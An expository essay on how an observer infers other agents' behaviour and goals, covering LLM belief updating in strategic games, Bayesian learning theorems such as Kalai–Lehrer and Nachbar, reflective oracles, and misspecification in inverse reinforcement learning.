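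*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this holds over longer interactions. It compares each change in a language model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires, across 800 trials of repeated games in which the model had to identify an opponent's type, 2,000 of a simplified poker game and 1,168 of a game in which players look for an impostor. Both the beliefs that the models stated and those measured inside them agreed less with Bayes' rule as the interaction went on. In the repeated games, each type of opponent chose its moves with fixed probabilities, so the setting should have suited a Bayesian learner.

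The comparison uses a correlation, which misses some kinds of error. A language model that reacted to every move exactly three times as strongly as it should would still have a perfect correlation of 1. A high correlation therefore wouldn't guarantee that the model's confidence was right.

A wrong judgement can also come from a lack of evidence. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a language model played against fixed strategies and saw only the last ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it misidentified its opponent in almost half of the rounds. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it learned to cooperate. As mutual defections built up, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects.

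After ten rounds of mutual defection, however, both opponents leave the same record, so no method could tell them apart from that record alone. The language model would have to cooperate once and see what happened. With the payoffs from earlier examples, cooperating once loses one point. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, continued cooperation then earns two more points per round than mutual defection. Misidentifying an opponent that moves at random may not lose the model any points, because defecting is the best reply anyway.

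Language models also have expectations about partners they have never met. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measures these expectations with chains of questions, each based on the previous answer. The chains started from nine levels of trustworthiness, from 0.1 to 0.9. If a learner uses Bayes' rule and draws its answers from its posterior, such a chain eventually reflects its prior, wherever it started. The chains converged, and the resulting priors helped predict how much the models themselves returned in a trust game.

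Training can shift these expectations. *Social Priors* (2026) trained language models on descriptions of AI users as either prosocial or antisocial, then had them play the trust game with $10. A version of OLMo, an open language model, sent an unfamiliar person an average of $3.4 after the prosocial training and $1.1 after the antisocial training, compared with $2.3 for the original. But when asked what they would get back if they sent the full $10, the prosocial version expected slightly less than the antisocial one ($12.6 versus $13.2). Both expected to profit from sending everything, yet both kept most of the money, so expected repayment alone doesn't explain their choices.

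A record of the partner's behaviour changed these models' decisions, but more evidence didn't always remove the difference between models trained in the two ways. Some difference is compatible with Bayes' rule. Suppose two observers estimate how often a partner keeps promises, and each starts with ten imaginary promises. One assumes that eight were kept and the other assumes that two were, so their estimates start 0.60 apart. After both see the same ten real promises, their estimates are 0.30 apart, and after 90 they are 0.06 apart. A difference that lasted through hundreds of observations would be harder to justify.

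Different language models may also judge trustworthiness by different standards. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of identical models played the diner's dilemma, in which people split a bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave other players an average trust score of 2.58, compared with 1.17 for GPT-5.2, although both earned an average of 2.00 points. The equal payoffs suggest that the gap in trust may come partly from the model giving the scores, though they don't prove that the players behaved identically.

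### What an observer gains and loses by leaving out the mind

A counter stores only two numbers for each partner and needs far less computation than an observer that reasons about the partner's beliefs. It can also learn how reliable a partner is, however unexpected the partner's motives are, as long as that reliability doesn't change. A learned observer can judge a new partner quickly, from its first few moves, by applying patterns learned from thousands of earlier partners.

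But the record has to belong to the right partner and come from the right circumstances. Jøsang and Ismail note that a trader can escape a bad reputation by changing its name. A seller who has kept two promises and broken eight has an estimate of 0.25, which returns to 0.5 under a new name. Trusting all newcomers less would remove this advantage but also penalize the honest ones.

Circumstances can change without showing in the record. If a reliable supplier is about to go bankrupt, its past deliveries will look the same as they did a month earlier. An observer who knows about the debts and understands how they affect the supplier's incentives can foresee the trouble. An observer that only counts past deliveries can't, and a learned observer can only if it has access to the debts and was trained on similar cases. When a learned observer gets such a case wrong, its designers may also struggle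 to find the cause, because the faulty assumption is spread across the training data and the network rather than written in one line they could correct.

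## Can the true behaviour of other agents be in the model?

The observer that judged a clumsy friend hostile had only two types on its list. It would have reached the right verdict if the list had included a third type, friendly but slipping in 25% of rounds. One response to misspecification is to give the observer a prior broad enough to guarantee that it includes the other agent's true behaviour. Critics reply that this fails when the other agent is also an observer. Each agent's behaviour then depends on its model of the other, and a list broad enough for one agent tends to produce behaviour that is missing from the other's list. Both sides have proved theorems, which are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

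### What a grain of truth guarantees

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the main result in favour of rich priors. In an infinitely repeated game, a Bayesian player eventually predicts play accurately if their prior contains a grain of truth. This means that the prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players really use.

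A short calculation shows why. Suppose the observer gives the partner's true strategy a prior probability of w. The probability M that the observer gives to any history h is then

M(h) = w × P(h) + (1 − w) × R(h) ≥ w × P(h)

Here P(h) is the probability of the history under the true strategy, and R(h) is its average probability under the rest of the list. The ratio P(h) ÷ M(h) can't exceed 1 ÷ w, however long the game lasts. Its logarithm measures how much better the true strategy has predicted the partner's moves than the observer has, summed over all rounds. On average, each round adds the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observer's forecast from the true probabilities. The expected total of these divergences is therefore at most ln(1 ÷ w), even over infinitely many rounds, so the divergences must shrink towards zero.

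With a prior weight of one in a thousand, the total is at most 6.9. If the partner has two possible moves, a forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points adds at least 0.02. The observer will therefore make, on average, at most about 345 forecasts that are wrong by that much or more, even in an endless game. Unlike Berk's theorem, this argument doesn't need independent observations, so it also covers a partner who learns, holds a grudge or reacts to the observer.

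Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds under a weaker condition than having the true strategy in the model. The condition, absolute continuity, is that any set of histories with positive probability under the real strategies also has positive probability under the observer's beliefs. Suppose a partner always cooperates, but the observer's model contains only the trigger type, which cooperates until the observer defects. If the observer never defects, both strategies produce the same history, so the observer's forecasts are correct. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions of play, which an observer can make without knowing the partner's type.

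Absolute continuity is still stricter than it looks, because it applies to infinite histories. The observer of the clumsy friend gives some probability to every finite run of moves, but is certain that the friend's long-run defection rate is either 5% or 50%. The actual rate is 25%, so absolute continuity fails and the observer's forecasts settle on the wrong rate. But forecasts can sometimes become accurate without absolute continuity. An observer who initially considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 25%, yet its forecasts approach 25%.

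Albrecht and colleagues extended the theorem to games whose state changes as the players act and used it to prove their result about the product posterior.

Kalai and Lehrer also concluded that when all such players see every action, know their own payoffs and choose best replies to their beliefs, play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing strategy alone. Play reaches this point because, once the players' forecasts are accurate, their strategies are nearly best replies to what the others really do.

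### Why the best reply falls off the list

The theorem does not show how players could come to have a grain of truth about each other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case in which they do. Two players of the iterated prisoner's dilemma consider only strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One of these strategies never defects first. Whatever a player's prior over these strategies, the best reply is to cooperate until the other player seems likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. This reply is also one of the strategies they consider, so both players have a grain of truth.

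Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks this property. After a round of mutual defection, every strategy on the longer list keeps defecting. But a patient player who thinks the partner may be using tit-for-tat can do better by cooperating once to see whether the partner then cooperates.

The same thing happens in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins a point from B if the coins match and loses one to B if they differ. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow any of four rules. A shows heads in round 1 and tails in round 2, and B's next two moves reveal the rule.

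| B's rule | B in round 2 | B in round 3 | How A wins from round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | heads | heads | show heads |
| Always tails | tails | tails | show tails |
| Copy A's last move | heads | tails | repeat A's own last move |
| Do the opposite of A's last move | tails | heads | switch every round |

A wins every round from round 4 on. If A had to use one of the four rules itself, its best choice would be to copy B's last move, which would win about three quarters of rounds on average. So in a long game, A's best reply is a program that tests B and adapts, which none of the four rules does. If B reasons the same way, B's strategy isn't on A's list either. The players can add the testing program to their lists, but the best reply to the longer list may be even more complicated.

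In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) proved that this problem cannot be solved for a broad class of lists. He first notes that no prior can cover every strategy. Whatever rule A uses to forecast B's next move, B could have a strategy of always making the move that is less likely under that rule. In every round, A would then have given B's actual move a probability of at most one half. A can therefore learn to predict B only if B's strategy is among those that A's beliefs allow for.

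Nachbar calls the strategies on the players' lists conventional. He asks whether each player can learn to predict the other whenever both play conventional strategies, while also having a best reply that is conventional.

He also requires the lists to be neutral, because a list containing only an equilibrium would build in what the theory is supposed to explain. Neutral lists don't depend on the payoffs, treat both players and all actions alike, and don't shrink when players have more actions. If a strategy is on the list, so are its trivial variants, such as one that swaps heads and tails. For every strategy that randomises, the list also includes a deterministic one that only makes moves the randomising one might make. The strategies that depend on at most the last ten rounds form a neutral list, as do those that a finite computer program can carry out.

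In matching pennies, the two requirements contradict each other. Suppose A has a deterministic best reply, s, on its list. Because the lists are neutral, B's list includes a strategy that predicts s's next move and shows the opposite side. Against that strategy, s loses every round. But A is supposed to be able to learn to predict everything on B's list, so it would come to foresee B's moves, and a best reply would use that knowledge to stop losing. Since s keeps losing, it can't be a best reply to A's beliefs.

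A can't avoid this problem by randomising. A randomised strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic strategy it mixes is also a best reply. Neutrality implies that at least one of these deterministic strategies is on the list, and the same argument rules it out as a best reply.

The theorem covers repeated games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round. In general the players must also care little enough about the future, but in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to meet but prefer different places, the result holds however patient they are. Nachbar argues that cautious beliefs alone can't guarantee successful prediction in these games, but he doesn't claim that prediction must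 fail.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) later generalised the theorem. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues in reply that the theorem requires too much of players, who need only learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, players can both learn and optimise in many of the games the theorem covers, including coordination games. This makes sense, because a player who gains from coordinating has no reason to deviate from what the other player predicts.

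### Rational players with private tastes

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion without restricting the players' prior beliefs or how they learn. In the paper's version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a snack that depends on which sides the two players showed. Each player's tastes stay the same from day to day, but the other player doesn't know them.

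A rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B loses 1 point whenever it buys A a snack, and that B gets chips worth 1 point if it wins by showing heads or a coke worth 1.03 if it wins by showing tails. If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, heads is worth (1 − p) − p to B and tails is worth 1.03p − (1 − p). These are equal only when p is exactly 2 ÷ 4.03, or about 0.4963.

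In every round, the probability is zero that B's forecast is exactly equal to the value of p that would make B indifferent. After ten rounds, for example, there are 4^10 possible histories, or about a million, so the forecast can have at most about a million different values. It can't depend on B's own tastes, because A doesn't know them and so can't act on them. Those tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, and so is the value of p that would make B indifferent.

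So neither player ever randomises. One of them loses each round, and the loser would have played differently if they had given the other's actual move more than about a 50% chance. Since the other player was certain to make that move, the loser's forecast is off by about 50 percentage points or more in every round.

This simple version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round. To extend it to players who plan ahead, Foster and Young suppose that both learn to predict, then derive a contradiction. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, so if both forecast correctly, neither can expect to come out far ahead. If either became nearly certain to show a particular side, the other would foresee it and win. Both must therefore keep randomising for many rounds in a row. This again requires their payoffs to satisfy an exact equation, which happens with probability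 zero. So at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles near an equilibrium. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, predictions are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

The proof requires payoffs that are private and vary continuously, though the variation can be very small. The players must optimise exactly and learn only from each other's actions. The game must also be close to one of pure conflict in which both players randomise over all their actions in every equilibrium. The argument doesn't apply to players who follow the softmax rule, because they randomise even when one move is slightly better than the other. The proof is therefore a weaker obstacle than it first appears for noisy agents such as people.

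An observer who counts moves may not notice that the players are failing to predict each other. Foster and Young note that if both players use fictitious play, the overall frequencies of heads and tails approach their equilibrium values, even though each player is certain of their own move in almost every round.

### Programs that ask about themselves

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. Leike and colleagues avoid this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that programs can query. Each query is about whether a particular program, given some input, will output heads with a probability greater than p. That program may also query the oracle, and may even be the one making the query.

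Such questions can create a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output heads, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs tails, and if it always answers no, the program outputs heads, so both answers are false. But the oracle has to be right only when the true probability is above or below p, and may answer at random when it is exactly p. Here p is one half. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability one half, so a random answer is allowed.

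Players can use the oracle in the same way to choose a move. Suppose heads is worth V(H) and tails V(T), both between 0 and 1. A player writes a program that outputs heads with probability ½ × (V(H) − V(T) + 1), and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than ½. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the oracle must answer yes. If the moves are worth the same, the oracle may randomise its answer, with probabilities that make all the players' forecasts and choices consistent.

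Leike and colleagues list every strategy that a program can carry out using random coin tosses and the oracle. Some programs never produce an output, and for these the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. The list includes all computable strategies. A best reply to beliefs about the strategies on the list also needs only a program and the oracle, so it is on the list too. A list of ordinary finite programs doesn't have this property, because it is neutral and Nachbar's theorem applies to it.

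Leike and colleagues' main result concerns players who don't know the rules of the game. A grain of truth isn't enough for such a player to learn to act well, because a Bayesian player may believe an action is too dangerous to try and so never find out that it is safe. To make players explore, they use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all the players do this, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best reply approaches one in any computable game.

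*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that the 2016 paper, with which it shares two authors, did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. That problem was about Bayesian players in a known repeated game, whereas the 2016 paper proved convergence for Thompson sampling. The 2016 paper suggested that its method could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not prove this.

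To fill the gap, Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy, ζ, that is on the list and represents uncertainty over all the strategies on it. For each listed strategy, there is a fixed fraction c > 0 such that ζ gives every history at least c times the probability that the strategy gives it. The observer's forecasts converged earlier because of the same inequality, with w in place of c. Players who model each opponent as ζ and choose best replies therefore meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising, with heads about half the time, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomise.

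This is consistent with Nachbar's result because the list isn't neutral. It includes a randomising strategy that has no deterministic counterpart. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list is some numbered program, so each one makes a move in some round that the randomising strategy would never make. Nachbar's argument requires a deterministic best reply on the list, and this list may not contain one.

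Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because the players' payoffs have to be computable. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a payoff drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being computable, and the two theorems are about different games. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can affect the players' beliefs enough to make two moves worth exactly the same. The restriction on payoffs is easy to accept for a machine that stores them as finite numbers, but it is harder to see why a real agent's beliefs would be adjusted so precisely.

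### Agents without a shared oracle

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of answers that converges to the oracle's. We can stop the program at any time and take its latest answer, but we can't tell whether it has run for long enough. Deciding whether a program will ever finish is limit-computable in the same sense. We can run the program and answer "no" until it finishes and "yes" from then on. This is eventually right for every program, but a "no" might still change.

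Their procedure orders all possible questions to the oracle and builds tables of answers to the first k of them, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k). It can check in finite time whether a table is consistent with running the programs for k steps, and then tries to extend the table to the next question. For ten questions there are about 10^30 possible tables, although the search need not examine them all. A real agent could stop early and act on a preliminary table, but the convergence theorems don't bound that table's error. Two agents that stopped at different times might also have different answers.

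The players must also all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Many reflective oracles are possible, and any probability distribution over behaviour can be computed with at least one of them. So a player with a different oracle can again behave in ways that the others' priors rule out.

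Idealised agents that share an oracle can therefore avoid misspecification in principle. Bounded agents have no such guarantee when they reason about each other, but an observer can often include the true behaviour of a simpler partner in its model. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. The same limit applies to the levels in an I-POMDP, because two agents can't each be one level above the other.

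*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* assumes that language models never rule out anything that can happen. This isn't enough to guarantee accurate forecasts, since the observer of the clumsy friend also met that condition.

Even a prior that contains the truth can be of little use in a short relationship. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of 2^(−n) to a strategy that takes n bits to program, so that simpler strategies get more weight. The earlier limit on the number of forecasts that are wrong by 10 percentage points then becomes about 35 for each bit, or 35,000 for a program of 1,000 bits. The observer may learn much faster, as it does when it chooses among ten very different types, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and few partners interact 35,000 times. A designer may do better with a short list of types that probably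 omits the true one, or with a set of partial models instead of a single prior.

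## Does predicting behaviour reveal the intention behind it?

An observer can predict another agent perfectly without knowing what kind of agent it is. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner that may respond to a defection by defecting forever. The probability that it does so is 10% if it is a patient type and 50% if it is a touchy one. Suppose the observer initially considers the two types equally likely, defects once, and sees the partner retaliate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the partner is touchy is now 83%, and it stays there however long they play, because both types now always defect. If the observer never defects, it predicts every move just as well, and its belief stays at 50%.

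Not knowing which type the partner is doesn't harm the observer, because the two types behave differently only in situations that will not come up again. It would matter to a friend who is about to start dealing with a partner of the same type, because a touchy partner is five times as likely as a patient one to end cooperation after a single mistake.

The observer here has a correct model but cannot tell the two types apart, because both fit what it has seen. An observer with a wrong behavioural model may instead find that the evidence clearly favours the wrong intention. More of the same evidence solves neither problem. The first observer needs new kinds of evidence or extra assumptions, and the second needs a better model.

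### One behaviour, many goals

The patient and touchy types at least behave differently in some situations. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation can work out its goals. They divide the agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

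Suppose a shopkeeper always returns the money when a customer overpays. At least three accounts fit everything she does.

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | to give the money back | takes the action that serves her goal best |
| Dishonest and perverse | to keep the money | takes the action that serves her goal worst |
| No goals | nothing | returns the money out of fixed habit |

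An account like the perverse one exists for every agent. If p is the planner and R the reward function, define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

because the two reversals cancel. The same thing happens when the agent makes mistakes. Under the softmax rule, a shopkeeper who values returning the money at 2 points more than keeping it, with β = 1, returns it 88% of the time. So does one who values keeping it at 2 points more and has β = −1.

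Armstrong and Mindermann add an account in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, so that it wants to do exactly what it does. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores rewards. Watching the shopkeeper in more situations can't help, because the observer already knows what she would do in all of them.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the shopkeeper's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, at least one reward function fits the shopkeeper's behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

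### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation of behaviour is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward function.

For any account that fits, applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour. That takes only one short instruction, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few short instructions are also enough to turn that description into the account with no goals, which is therefore always close in length to the shortest account that fits. The perverse account is about as long as the honest one because they differ only by two changes of sign.

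The result depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account is a single character and every other account is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as changing a sign, take only short programs. This requirement is fair, but "short" has no exact meaning. If each extra bit halves an account's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. Those ten bits could count against the correct account, because "pick the smallest" is no harder to program than "pick the largest".

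They also argue that any account people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones, because it has to include the strength of each of the agent's biases. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and a full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind. A reasonable account therefore contains information about whoever is judging, which the agent's behaviour can't supply.

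This part of the argument is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann don't claim to have proved. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the conjecture is false, the reasonable account is about as simple as the absurd ones, and if it is true, the absurd ones are simpler.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't favour the reasonable account either. The account with no goals remains just as simple if the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function also fails to exclude this account, because the simplest reward function is that of an agent that wants nothing.

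### What extra assumptions can do

People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

The softmax rule with a positive β is a strong assumption of this kind. It excludes both the perverse shopkeeper and the one who returns money only from habit. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the rule is exactly right and the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities, the observer can recover how the agent's goals rank every possible policy, meaning every rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem completely, but only by assuming something that behaviour could never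 have shown.

An observer that can look inside the agent has another way to infer its intention. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand. Bob has been playing confidently, but only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her. Alice may want to win money, or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him. One program for Alice could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in the hand if the chance is above half. Another could estimate it from Bob's confidence and stay in if the chance is below half. Both programs stay in, but someone reading the code could tell which Alice wants money. However, the reader would have to be sure that the number labelled as her chance of winning plays that role, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

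### Which wrong models still find the right goal

Skalse and Abate study how wrong an observer's model of an agent's behaviour can be before the inferred goals are wrong too. They suppose that the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities exactly and finds a reward function that would produce them under the assumed model. They use two standards to decide whether an error in the model is harmful. The looser standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

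| Observer's assumption | Finds the best policies if the agent really | Finds the full ranking if the agent really |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often | follows the softmax rule with any positive β |
| Perfect choice | chooses perfectly, using every best action | no guarantee, even if the agent chooses perfectly |

Suppose a man likes soup best, then salad, then burgers. He picks soup 60% of the time, salad 10%, and burgers 30% because they are at the front of the counter. An observer who assumes the softmax rule correctly identifies his favourite but wrongly concludes that he prefers burgers to salad. If the burgers' position led him to choose them 60% of the time, the observer would get his favourite wrong as well. The softmax model therefore works despite many kinds of random error, but it fails when a bias makes a worse option the most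 common choice.

Skalse and Abate's observer can tolerate a wrong β because it can multiply all the values by any positive number, which exactly makes up for the error. It also has unlimited data. The observer in the earlier corridor example had only two goals to choose from, each with fixed values, so a wrong β changed the goal it favoured.

An observer can infer very wrong goals if it is even slightly wrong about how actions affect the surroundings or about the discount rate, γ, which sets how much future payoffs count. Skalse and Abate prove this for nearly any sensible behavioural model, including perfect choice and softmax. In 2023, they had expected that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct goals.

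Skalse and Abate tested that expectation a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are mostly unrelated. If the observer assumes a discount rate that is even slightly wrong, or is wrong about how even one action works, it can't guarantee that the distance between the reward function it infers and the true one is below 0.5.

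### A small error about patience

An invented case based on one of Skalse and Abate's examples shows how this happens. An agent can go straight to its destination, for a value of 0, or take a two-step detour. It enjoys the first step, worth +37, and dislikes the second, worth −40. It discounts the second step by a factor of 0.90, so the detour is worth 37 − 0.90 × 40 = +1. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, it takes the detour 73% of the time.

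The observer assumes a discount rate of 0.95. At that rate, an agent with the true goals, +37 for the first step and −40 for the second, would value the detour at 37 − 0.95 × 40 = −1 and make it only 27% of the time, so the observer rejects those goals. The opposite goals, −37 and +40, give −37 + 0.95 × 40 = +1, which fits the behaviour perfectly. Many other goals also fit, and the agent's behaviour cannot rule out the opposite ones.

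The same reversal can happen when the two rates are much closer, as long as the payoffs are larger.

| True rate | Assumed rate | True payoffs of the two steps | Detour at the true rate | Detour at the assumed rate | Opposite goals at the assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | +37, −40 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | +181, −200 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.90 | 0.901 | +1,801, −2,000 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

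In each row, two large payoffs nearly cancel, so a small error in weighing one against the other changes the sign of the result. A small error in recording the agent's behaviour can also change the sign. An agent with almost no preference between two routes might choose the left one 50.1% of the time, and an observer who recorded 49.9% would infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions with small payoffs doesn't solve this, because large payoffs can also nearly cancel.

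A mistake about the surroundings can have an equally large effect. Suppose an agent on an icy floor steps to the right, and is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Landing straight to the right is worth −1 to the agent, and landing on either diagonal is worth +2. Stepping right is worth +1 on average, so the agent often does it. An observer who thinks the floor is dry will conclude that the agent likes landing straight to the right. If the observer then tries to help by drying the floor and moving the agent to the right, the agent will end up in the position it dislikes.

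These theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of badly matched goals removes the guarantee, even if the inference works for most other pairs. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and suggest that an observer who already knows something about the agent's goals may be able to exclude the bad cases. Suppose the observer in the detour example knows that neither payoff is larger than 10 in either direction. Confusing 0.90 with 0.95 can then change the value of the detour by at most 0.5, so the observer will get the direction of any preference stronger than that right. The theorems don't show that real inferences usually fail, but an observer needs a reason to think its own case isn't a bad one.

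### Wrong about the options

An observer can understand how an agent chooses but be wrong about which options it is choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

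The error comes from the sum in the softmax rule, which covers the options the robot thinks she had. Suppose she prefers either the cheap packet or the flashy one by 2 points, with β = 1. If she noticed only the flashy packet, she would have bought it either way, so her choice is no evidence of which she prefers. A robot that thinks she saw both packets will go from even odds to 88% confidence that she prefers the flashy one. After three such purchases, the odds will be about 400 to 1.

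Freedman and colleagues tested different mistakes of this kind in simulation. A simulated human showed a robot the best route it knew across a grid containing lava. The robot inferred how much the human minded lava and long journeys from a list of routes it assumed the human could have shown. It then planned its own route. The researchers compared the result with that of a robot given the human's real options. The table gives the average points lost through each kind of mistake over 24 cases. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points, and a negative number means that the mistake helped.

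| Did the human have the best route available? | Robot's list of the human's options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes | leaves some out | 0.04 |
| yes | includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| yes | does both | −0.001 |
| no | includes extra ones | 0.228 |
| no | does both | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row because the robot usually still chose an equally good route. A few large losses, including one of almost 25 points, produced the high average in the last row.

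The robot's inference goes so wrong in these cases because the human's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. Suppose the human knows only two poor routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. If the robot's list omits the other poor route and includes several shorter, safer ones, the human seems to have rejected the better routes, so the robot concludes that the human likes lava and long journeys. If the list included both of the human's routes, it would contain at least one route worse than the chosen one, which would limit the error.

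Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the list of options too long rather than too short. This reduces the risk of the worst error, but it doesn't prevent the mistake about the peanuts, which came from including an option the shopper hadn't noticed. The human's options were mostly chosen at random, so the averages don't measure how often real people would cause each kind of error.

In a further test, the human had the more realistic bias of considering only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's model of the human also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one extra route lowered the robot's score by 0.666 points.

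### Learn the biases, change the setting, or ask

The most direct response is to learn the agent's biases from data instead of assuming them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review two studies of this approach. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong behavioural models could cause large errors in the inferred goals, but that more accurate models reduced the errors. This suggests that the worst case isn't typical. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the goals in separate steps, and found this difficult in practice.

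Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer that learns an agent's biases and goals together from the same behaviour can always explain that behaviour with a different combination of the two. The observer could instead learn them in separate steps, first learning the biases in a task where it knows the goal, such as a game with a cash prize, and then using them to infer goals in other tasks. But biases don't always carry over between tasks. For example, Alanqary and colleagues' estimates of β differed widely between the maze and the lettered blocks.

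Watching the agent in several environments can resolve ambiguities that remain after watching it in one. Suppose the second step of the detour now comes two periods after the first instead of one. At its true discount rate, the agent values the detour at 37 − 0.81 × 40 = +4.6 and makes it 99% of the time. An agent with the opposite goals and the observer's assumed rate of 0.95 would make it only 29% of the time, so the observer can reject those goals. If the observer fits payoffs to both environments while still assuming 0.95, it will infer about +73 and −76, which have the right signs but are almost twice the true sizes.

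Observing an agent in more environments can't rule out that it has the opposite goals and always pursues them badly, because such an agent would behave the same in every environment as one that pursues the apparent goals well. The choice of environments also matters. Skalse and Abate prove that even with a correct behavioural model, goals inferred in one environment may lead to the wrong policies in another where the effects of actions or the discount rate differ.

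The observer could also ask the agent what it wants. A truthful answer about whether it enjoys the first step of the detour would settle the sign. But answering is also behaviour, so the observer needs a model of how goals produce answers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. An agent with something to gain may also lie. Questions about the agent's options may be easier to answer than questions about its goals. The robot that misjudged the shopper only had to ask whether she had seen the cheaper packet, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots check their lists of options with people like this.

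### When predictions are enough

An observer who only needs to predict or copy an agent can often do so without determining the agent's goals. Skalse and Abate note that a system that learns to imitate an expert doesn't need the expert's true goals if the goals it infers help it imitate well. Similarly, if a partner has already switched to defecting forever, the observer's best reply doesn't depend on how easily the partner was provoked.

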